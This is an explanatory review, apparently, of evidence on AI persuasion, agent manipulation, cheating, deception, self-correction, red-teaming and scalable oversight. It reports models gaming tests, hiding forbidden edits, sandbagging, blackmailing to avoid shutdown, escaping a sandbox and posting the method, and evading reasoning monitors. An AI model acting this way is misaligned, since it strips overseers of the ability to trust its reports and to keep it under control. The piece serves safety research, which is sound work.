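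Human persuaders did not catch up by studying the AI. The researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterward, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but moved opinions only 1.0 point further than before, a difference that could easily be chance. Limiting the length and speed of AI messages would do more to close the gap, but the people who deploy persuasive AI would have to accept the limit.

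### Manipulation of AI agents

As people hand errands to AI agents, a dishonest website can manipulate the agent instead of the customer. Many sites already use dark patterns, which are designs that trick users into doing something they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box that adds expensive delivery. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks that each contained a dark pattern, 100 of them taken from real websites. An agent could always avoid the trick and still complete the task. The study recorded separately whether the agent completed the task and whether the trick worked.

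On the 600 tasks the researchers generated themselves, the tricks worked on human volunteers 31% of the time and on the leading agents 60% to 79% of the time. The researchers then varied the size of one model, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and the amount of reasoning another could do, measured in tokens (fragments of words).

| Agent's model | Trick worked | Task completed |
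|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 38.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 73.7% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 256 reasoning tokens | 37.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 reasoning tokens | 71.2% | 26.9% |

One task shows how extra reasoning can hurt. The agent had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up appeared with a message to secure "Air Fryer B" before it was gone forever. With little room to reason, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as ordinary marketing and chose another product. With much more room to reason, it also closed the pop-up, but later reconsidered it as a possible sign that the product was worthwhile and bought Air Fryer B.

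Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but some of the increase probably occurs because larger models more often get far enough to encounter the trick. The smallest Qwen model completed 11.7% of its tasks and fell for the trick in 38.5%, so it did neither in at least about half of its attempts. An agent that gets lost before the checkout can't buy the expensive delivery. Customers are still harmed when an agent buys something they did not want, but the trend could reverse once agents nearly always reach the checkout.

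There are some signs that more capable models can better resist manipulation. Dark patterns worked on GPT-5 in 70.8% of attempts, against 78.5% for the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI's o3 did not become more vulnerable when it reasoned for longer. Anthropic also reports that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, a related attack that uses unauthorised instructions in a page or file. Cuvin and colleagues found that warning agents about dark patterns reduced the patterns' success by 12% on average, and that adding a second model to point out suspicious elements reduced it by 28.6%. Even with the second model, the agents completed only 58.3% of the tasks, compared with nearly all of them when the researchers removed the dark patterns.

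The harm from fooling an agent depends on how much the customer lets it do. An agent that only compares prices can give bad advice, while one with a credit card and access to email can spend money and give away private information. People will presumably grant more access as agents get better at ordinary tasks, whether or not agents have become harder to fool.

### Cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A much weaker model probably could not have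 done either, so models gain more ways to cheat as they become more capable.

The cheating made it impossible to tell how capable the model was. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because this removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

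METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under the usual rule, the model ranks about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Under the most generous rule, its time horizon is over 20 times as long. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. Working out how far capability rises while a flaw remains unfixed requires a measure of capability, and here the flaw itself, cheating, made that measure unreliable.

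Results from one model don't establish a trend. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts also affects how often a model cheats, and METR can only count the cheating it detects. The number of cheating attempts also doesn't measure how much harm they did. A model that steals the answer to a test task mostly misleads its testers. The same behaviour can do much more damage when a capable agent can reach other people's computers, as when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

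### Deception

Evidence about deception comes largely from developers, who publish a system card with each major model describing its abilities and the tests it went through. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes several cases in which early versions of the model did something forbidden and then hid it. One version obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate. Another found a way to edit files it had no permission to change and kept its edits out of the change history.

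Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model during these episodes and found activity associated with concealment and strategic manipulation. The model was therefore able to deceive, but such cases made up fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, and the company found no clear case in the final version.

In Anthropic's own tests, misbehaviour has mostly fallen or held steady while capability has risen:

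- Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely overall as the model before it, according to Anthropic, although some kinds of misbehaviour increased.
- Mythos Preview, which was far more capable, did better than any earlier Claude model on essentially every measure of alignment.
- Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Anthropic also found it much less likely than any previous model to leave flawed code unreported.
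- Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but, as Anthropic acknowledges, behaved less well than the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models.
- Mythos 5 behaved roughly as well as Opus 4.8.
- Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in July.

More capable models are not consistently more or less deceptive. Sonnet 5 did not behave better than its stronger relatives, and Mythos Preview was not the worst of the early group. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the most capable models of its time, cheated more than its predecessors. The most likely explanation is that a model's propensity to deceive or cheat depends heavily on how the company trains it. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement in the final Mythos Preview to training changes it made after seeing how earlier versions behaved, so this corrective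 feedback took place within the development of a single model.

A falling rate of detected deception is hard to interpret, because newer models may be more honest or just better at hiding their deception, and test awareness makes it harder to tell which. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches such clumsy misbehaviour would probably notice something worse. METR would be more worried if the next model showed far fewer problems, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

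Anthropic's answer to this worry gets weaker as models improve. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6 were not skilled enough to hide a consistent harmful goal across the huge number of conversations they took part in, so somebody should have seen signs of one. Mythos Preview came out of a similar training process, so it probably has no such goal either. But Anthropic gives this argument less weight than before, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than earlier jumps. By September the company was less sure of some of its conclusions, and its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

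### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that occasionally does something harmful at random is a different problem from one that keeps working towards the same harmful end. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They asked models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

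error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error. A model that chooses the wrong answer B every time has high bias. Variance is the inconsistent part, which is high if the model picks A, then D, then B. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes follow no pattern.

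The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, longer attempts were more erratic than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

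Hägele and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the result for the hardest questions was quite noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, they learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it steadily. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

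If they are right, growth is less likely to produce the most frightening kind of deception, in which a model works against its overseers over many months. Random errors are also easier to reduce in some settings. Averaging the answers from several attempts cut the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. That works for exam questions, but not for irreversible actions such as deleting a database.

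A forum critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the share of a model's error due to variance is a poor measure of danger. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, but it would not necessarily be safe. Suppose a model's total error falls from 0.10 to 0.02 while the part due to variance falls from 0.05 to 0.016. Bias and variance have both fallen, but variance's share of the error has risen from 50% to 80% because bias fell faster.

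Another objection in the critique is that the paper largely assumes away deceptive schemers. A model hiding a goal would have good reason to answer a science question correctly, so its scheming would not appear as an error. Hägele and colleagues measured errors against known correct answers, which is sensible for a benchmark but leaves out most of what an overseer would want to know about deception.

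The paper identifies an important exception. If developers reward the wrong thing in training, a more capable model may learn to pursue it more consistently, and this part of the bias could come to account for most of the remaining error. Reward hacking fits that description. GPT-5.6 Sol used varied exploits, but all of them served to raise its score. The paper is therefore better evidence against models spontaneously developing hidden goals than against models cheating more skilfully.

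### How a better-behaved model can pose more risk

Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to that point, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger, because they hire the guide for harder climbs and follow the guide to more dangerous places.

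For a model to cause harm in this way, it has to attempt something harmful and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* assesses these two chances separately. To get the expected harm, we also have to multiply by the damage that a success would do:

expected harm = number of tasks × chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × damage if it does

Better training makes a model less likely to attempt manipulation, deception or cheating, but greater capability can make an attempt more harmful and harder to catch. A skilled model can do more damage with the same access, especially if it is good at breaking into computer systems. It often solves problems in ways an ordinary user would not think of, so the user is less likely to notice when something is wrong. And because it is usually reliable, people give it more tasks and watch it less.

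An invented example shows how this can happen. Call an attempt that succeeds a failure, and suppose that a new model fails half as often as the old one but does three times as much damage each time:

- Old model: 10 failures per million tasks × $1,000 each = $10,000 of harm per million tasks.
- New model: 5 failures per million tasks × $3,000 each = $15,000 of harm per million tasks.

The new model is better behaved but does 50% more harm per task. If people also give it twice as many tasks, total harm triples.

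In one rare failure, an early version of Mythos Preview went beyond what a simulated user had asked it to do. The user asked it to try to escape from a restricted test computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It got broad internet access and sent the message, but then also posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. A less capable model with the same recklessness would probably have failed to escape. Anthropic believes that in cases like this the model was trying to finish a task by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal.

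The net effect on risk in real models is uncertain. A third-party *Overview* of the Mythos Preview card reports that destructive actions in testing fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations. If everything else stayed the same, the damage from each such action would have to grow about thirtyfold to cancel out that improvement. Anthropic nonetheless put the overall risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Its estimate covered more than destructive actions, including the chance that a model might tamper with safety research or plant flaws in code. Anthropic had to rely on judgement because nobody has measured all the quantities needed to calculate the risk.

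Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 essentially the same rating. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, his commentary on the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster. He adds that the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence that the risk is low. The system cards support the view that risk rose between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but the unchanged rating for Opus 4.8 does not show that it was still rising.

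Developers have to reduce failures as fast as the damage from each failure grows, and faster capability growth leaves them less time to do that. If the damage per failure triples with each generation of models, they have to cut the failure rate to a third each time to keep total damage from rising.

They also have to show that they have done it, which gets harder as failures become rarer. By a standard rule in statistics, a tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate one third as high takes about 900,000. AI can run and check many of these trials, but a trial counts only if it resembles real use and the checker would notice a failure.

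Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview did not resemble real use closely enough. The company admits it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let its staff use them. Its automated tests did not fully imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the worst behaviour occurred. Most of that behaviour came to light after staff had started using the model for real work.

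## Whether AI systems can examine and correct themselves

Testers can miss misbehaviour that only occurs in real use, but the model is always present when it misbehaves. If it could detect its failures and report or repair them, developers would find out sooner and with less human work.

Self-reflection includes a model's ability to revise an answer, judge its conduct against written principles, report its own misbehaviour, and detect its own internal states. Researchers train and measure these abilities in different ways, and a model that is good at one may be poor at another.

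### Revising an answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using that review. The researchers did not tell the models whether the first answer was right. For comparison, they also ran a version that used the known answers to stop as soon as a model was correct.

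| Test and model | First answer correct | After two reviews without help | With known answers as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| School maths, GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| Common sense, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| Common sense, GPT-4 | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The known answers helped because they kept the models from changing answers that were already right. On a multiple-choice test, learning that an answer is wrong also rules out one option. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues more generally that improvement with outside feedback does not necessarily show that a model can find its own mistakes. GPT-4, the more capable model, did not clearly do better than GPT-3.5. It kept its first answer more often, and its accuracy fell much less on common sense but more on maths.

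Training can improve self-correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked a Gemini model to try competition maths problems a second time. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because it changed 15.8% of its answers from right to wrong and only 4.6% from wrong to right. Versions trained to imitate successful corrections did at best 1.8 points better on their second attempt than on their first. Some hardly changed their answers, and others learned to correct the original model's mistakes but not their own.

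The researchers then rewarded the model for correcting mistakes it had just made. They first trained the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written, then rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. The original model lost 11.2 points by trying again. Training improved that result by 15.6 points, so the trained model presumably gained about 4.4 points from a second attempt. It corrected itself without help during the test, but an answer checker had supplied the rewards during training.

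Even a model that is good at repairing errors can lose accuracy by revising. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models that anyone can download. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*

where *A* is the share of first answers that are right, *R* is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *H* is the share of right answers that it spoils. On reading comprehension, Llama-3.1-70B got 89% right at first. It repaired 35% of its errors and spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers, but it had so many more right answers to spoil that it lost 1.1 points overall. With the same *R* and *H*, a model that started at 50% would gain about 15 points. One that started at 99% would break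 even only if it spoiled fewer than about one right answer in 280.

More capable models must therefore be much more careful about what they change. The evidence conflicts on whether they are also better at repairing errors. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study by Li found that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate because stronger models make deeper errors. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes self-critique without extra training as brittle and mostly useful for large models that already reason well. Both findings could be right if large models write better criticism but have harder mistakes left to criticise.

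A model could avoid some of the damage by revising only when its first answer looks doubtful. Zhang trained a small program to decide when to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence. For one model, revising every answer cut reading accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But the program sometimes blocked good revisions. Always revising would have raised another model's accuracy on cause and effect from 56% to 84%. With the program, it stayed at 56%. Zhang regards these results as exploratory.

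### Judging conduct against written principles

Most questions of conduct, unlike maths problems, have no right answer to check against, so developers write principles and train models to apply them. In deliberative alignment, an existing method, developers use these principles to shape the responses a model trains on, or the model reasons through them before it answers.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried something less direct with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained only what the model would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect:

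1. They had Haiku start ten thousand tasks and stopped it partway through each, sometimes after it had done something wrong.
2. They added a question, such as what the most honest next step would be.
3. They gave Haiku twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and had it write a few paragraphs applying them to the task.
4. They deleted the principles and trained Haiku to write the same reflection without them.

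In the tests that followed, nobody asked Haiku to reflect. One test used 27 records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one. Haiku had to take over and summarise progress. An AI grader scored each summary from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting it as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to mislead the user, a similar score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

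The researchers also checked why the training worked. It had strengthened patterns inside the model linked to words such as "honestly" and "ethical". Suppressing those patterns raised the score on the fake-bug test back to 0.22, so nearly all of that improvement depended on them. The role-play score rose only to 0.23, so something else also contributed to the improvement there.

These results come from one fairly small model, so they don't show whether a more capable one would benefit more. People wrote the principles, but Haiku interpreted them for each task.

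### A judge with the same flaw

A system with a flawed aim may use the same aim to judge itself. For example, a model trained to treat passing the tests as all that matters in programming may approve its own work even after rigging the tests. Making the model more capable might only lead it to apply the wrong standard more consistently.

Consulting more copies of the same model doesn't solve this problem. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate maths problems, accuracy was 83.0% using nine responses, compared with 88.2% when they took the most common of nine separate answers. Both methods can correct some mistakes, but neither helps when most of the copies make the same one. A different model may not share that mistake, which is one reason to have models audit each other.

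Self-knowledge can make oversight harder if a model recognises its misbehaviour and has a reason to hide it. A model that understands itself well could confess accurately, but it can also better predict which parts of its behaviour would alarm an overseer, which would make a cover-up more convincing.

### Rewarding honesty separately

Developers can respond by rewarding honest reports separately from success at the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test of this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it is asked to write a report listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores this report only for honesty. If the model cheated on the task and admits it, it earns the reward for honesty and keeps whatever it earned by cheating.

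Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessing honestly is usually easier for a model than fooling the confession grader, even though that grader can make mistakes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the task grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. Suppose a false confession would also succeed 50% of the time. An honest confession may succeed far more often, and so earn more reward, because the model can point to the exact lines where it cheated, which are easy to check.

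An OpenAI experiment provides good evidence that a model can learn to report cheating even while it is learning to cheat. The same weak grader scored the model's answers and its confessions. One task was to write a letter in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the grader got worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

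Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI put the chance that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess at 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all test cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that it failed to confess may be higher. If it misbehaved in a fifth of the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confusion, such as over ambiguous instructions, rather than deliberate deception.

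Barak and colleagues found a more worrying exception when they compared confessions before and after a later round of training. The training made the model more likely to admit most kinds of misbehaviour, but it appeared to make confessions worse in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the limit. The researchers call most of these cases borderline, but the cases fit a weakness in the argument. A grader can check that an answer is wrong much more easily than why the model gave it, so honesty about motives may be harder to reward.

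Neither OpenAI post compares weaker and stronger models. Going by the argument alone, greater capability could help or hurt, because a better model could explain its cheating more clearly but could also lie more convincingly. If honest confessions convinced the grader 97% of the time and lies 95%, honesty would still earn more reward, but the difference might be too small for training to teach it reliably.

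Rewarding confessions separately also doesn't remove all the consequences of confessing. OpenAI wants to use confessions to diagnose problems and improve training, so a model acting to preserve a hidden aim could lose it by confessing, even if the confession didn't lower its reward. So far the method has worked best against reward hacking, where the evidence is easy to point to and the model may have no aim beyond a high score.

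### Detecting internal states

Even an honest model can't report what it has no access to. Models have also read many human descriptions of thoughts and feelings, so they can produce a convincing account of their inner workings without examining them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes testing in 2025 whether Claude models could detect their own internal states, by planting a known state and checking whether the model noticed it.

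Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a model's internal activity when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern for that word. He then added the pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. He also told the model that half of the trials were controls with no injection, in a prompt that the later paper *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) printed in full. To succeed, the model had to notice the injection and identify the word before the word appeared elsewhere in its output, because otherwise it might have guessed from reading that output.

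Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts in about 20% of trials with the best settings, and the publicly released models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. In one strange failure, after "ocean" was injected, Opus denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident, but when he also planted the pattern for "bread" in its earlier activity, it accepted the word as intentional. So the model was consulting its earlier state to judge what it had intended, which an honest confession requires. But when that earlier state was misleading, the model's report was false.

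Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best. Among the others, capability did not strongly predict success, and how Anthropic trained them after their initial training made a large difference. Lindsey thinks introspection may improve as models become more capable, and warns that introspection might also make deception more advanced.

Gurnee and colleagues studied which internal states newer Claude models can report. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they averaged across a thousand texts to find the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. This let them read words the model was ready to say but had not said.

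These patterns made up only about 6% to 7% of the model's representation of a typical concept, but they largely determined its reports. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an example of something, such as a sport, and then replaced part of its representation of that example with the corresponding part for another, such as rugby for soccer. When they swapped the small reportable part, the substitute became one of the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest. The model therefore does a lot of processing that it can't describe. Gurnee and colleagues say that misbehaviour might take place in this processing if it is practised enough, in which case even an honest model could fail to report it.

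Models also leave out things they could report. The researchers forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin an answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in its internal activity, yet it argued for the choice in 88% of cases. In another test, an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. As the model read the scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its internal activity. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 when the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to recognising a test. They had to examine the model's internal activity to learn this, because its good behaviour would not have revealed it.

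Larger models tended to be better at keeping a requested idea active while copying unrelated text. In one trial, Sonnet 4.5 worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. This self-control is useful, but it also means a model's written text may not show everything the model is working out.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Overseers have nonetheless learned a lot from written reasoning. METR, for example, found cheating when it reviewed GPT-5's reasoning. Barak and colleagues point out that such reasoning has no purpose except to help with the task, unlike a confession. Overseers can therefore find problems in it that nobody thought to ask about, whereas a confession covers only the questions in its form.

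A model's record of its reasoning can be incomplete, and a model that has learned to control what it writes can leave out the part an overseer needs to see. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described monitoring these records as valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI based its concerns about evasion largely on tests in which it had told the model to avoid detection, so those tests do not show that Astra hides misbehaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

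Both changes could be real, but a monitor that relies on written reasoning would flag a model less often if it wrote down less of its reasoning, even if its behaviour had not changed. Evidence from the model's actions should therefore count for more. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting and extending a design that could eventually make reasoning unreadable. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard.

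Confessions could replace some of what overseers lose when they can't read a model's reasoning, since OpenAI found that confessions work even when a model writes no reasoning. In an early comparison by Barak and colleagues, though, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the reasoning. Many of those tests were a poor match for confessions because they asked what had influenced an answer, such as a hint, rather than whether the model had broken a rule. Still, overseers often want to know what influenced a model.

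### With and without an outside check

Self-reflection is most useful when the result is easy to check. A programming model can use reliable tests to decide which of its revisions to keep. If it reports that it edited a test file, a reviewer can look at that file instead of searching the whole project. This could reduce the time needed to detect and diagnose a flaw, including time spent waiting for people. Developers still have to fix the cause after the model reports what went wrong.

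Without an outside check, a model's admission of misbehavior is still useful, but a clean report is very weak evidence that it behaved well. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 tasks, confesses in 80 of those cases and never confesses falsely. Of its 920 clean reports, 20 are wrong, or about 2%. If a second model misbehaves equally often but confesses in only 10 cases, 90 of its 990 clean reports are wrong, or about 9%. A developer who counts confessions would think the second model behaves better. To tell the two apart, the developer needs tasks where it already knows what the model did and which the model can't distinguish from real work.

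## Whether adversarial testing keeps up with the systems it tests

A developer that can't rely on a model's account of itself has to test the model. Some adversarial testers, or red teams, look for faults in the model's own conduct, such as lying to a user about a mistake. Others pose as criminals and try to get past its safeguards, the training and filters that should stop it from helping with something like a biological weapon. An attack that gets past them is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests.

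### From a failed test to a fix

AI now does much of the work of finding failures. Petri, a free auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses two models. A researcher first describes a situation, such as one where the model under test learns something private that could clear another person of wrongdoing. An "auditor" model then acts out the situation over many turns, playing the user and inventing the results of any tool calls. A "judge" model reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception. Anthropic says a researcher can test a hypothesis about a model this way with only minutes of hands-on effort.

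In its first trial, Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tested 14 models in 111 situations and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 situations. Two auditor models each ran every situation once, which produced 362 conversations per tested model, and judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every conversation. A person who spent ten minutes on each conversation would need about 60 hours to read those with one model. The audit found that xAI's Grok 4 took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them to the user more often than any other model in the comparison.

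Even judges from three companies could all miss the same thing. People choose the situations. Anthropic advises them to read the transcripts too, because the auditor sometimes acts implausibly and needs better instructions.

Someone then has to fix the failure. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, puts a remedy in place and tests again. Reproduction matters because one bad transcript could be a judge's mistake, or a fluke, since a model may respond differently to the same input. AI can repeat an attempt hundreds of times at little cost. It can also keep looking for new attacks. OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would have taken a single chip about 80 years. The repair probably depends more on people, who have to decide whether to retrain the model or add a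 filter, and how many harmless requests they are willing to block by mistake.

Testers can't always confirm that a fix worked. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

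AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of the system card. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Blocking individual jailbreaks may therefore leave the underlying weakness in place. Better evidence of a fix would be that testers took much longer to find new ones.

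### When the model is more capable than the tester

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how jailbreak success changes as the target model becomes more capable than the attacker. They removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to take part, then tested 22 attackers on 29 targets in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

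An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Against any given target, success dropped sharply once the target outscored the attacker. For the typical target, the relationship was

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 1.73 × *gap* − 0.79

Here *p* is the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeds. The researchers convert both exam scores with ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), as they do *p*, and the gap is the attacker's converted score minus the target's. They assumed that a human tester would score 89.8%. The formula then predicts that this tester would succeed on 64% of requests against a model that scores 80%, 31% against one that also scores 89.8%, and 11% against one that scores 95%.

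This is a forecast based on AI attackers that imitate human tactics, and nobody has confirmed it with people. If it is right, human testers will find fewer jailbreaks as models improve. Models would then be safer against people of similar skill working by hand, but criminals can use AI too, and a model that defeats every human tester may still be jailbroken by a stronger AI attacker.

A test result can go out of date even if nobody changes the system. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting systems already in use whenever somebody releases a much stronger open model, because attackers can download it. Faster capability growth would bring these releases closer together, so developers would have to test more often to know whether their existing safeguards still work.

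Exam scores are an imperfect measure of skill at attack or defence. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering, perhaps because jailbreaking resembles persuasion. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than the formula predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training explains this, though some of the models were also known for refusing harmless requests.

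Developers can also train a model specifically to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that learned red-teaming by self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with one another. In one test, the model had to extract data from a coding agent in ten scenarios outside its training. It chose which scenario to attempt next and applied lessons from one to another. Panfilov and colleagues had pointed out that human testers learn in this way, which their own experiment did not capture. They also warned that earlier attackers trained against a particular model often did badly against newer ones. Whether a specialist like GPT-Red can keep up depends on how quickly developers can retrain it for each new generation of models.

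A correct warning can still fail to protect a weaker model from a more capable one. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) had AI buyers negotiate for a used car with AI sellers that knew its transmission was failing and were instructed to hide it. A small monitor model read each seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when it detected concealment. Warned buyers walked away more often, but the weaker ones often couldn't use the warning to make a fair counter-offer and still accepted bad deals.

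### Oversight as a contest

Developers hope to use weaker AI models that they trust to oversee stronger ones that they don't. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work by treating it as a game between two players. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

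chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

*G* is the overseer's rating and *H* is the rating of the model trying to defeat it. The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues give each AI model a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for how well it plays each side of a particular game. They model a player's rating in a game as flat while it is too weak to play, then rising in proportion to its general rating, then flat again once it plays as well as anyone could. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are.

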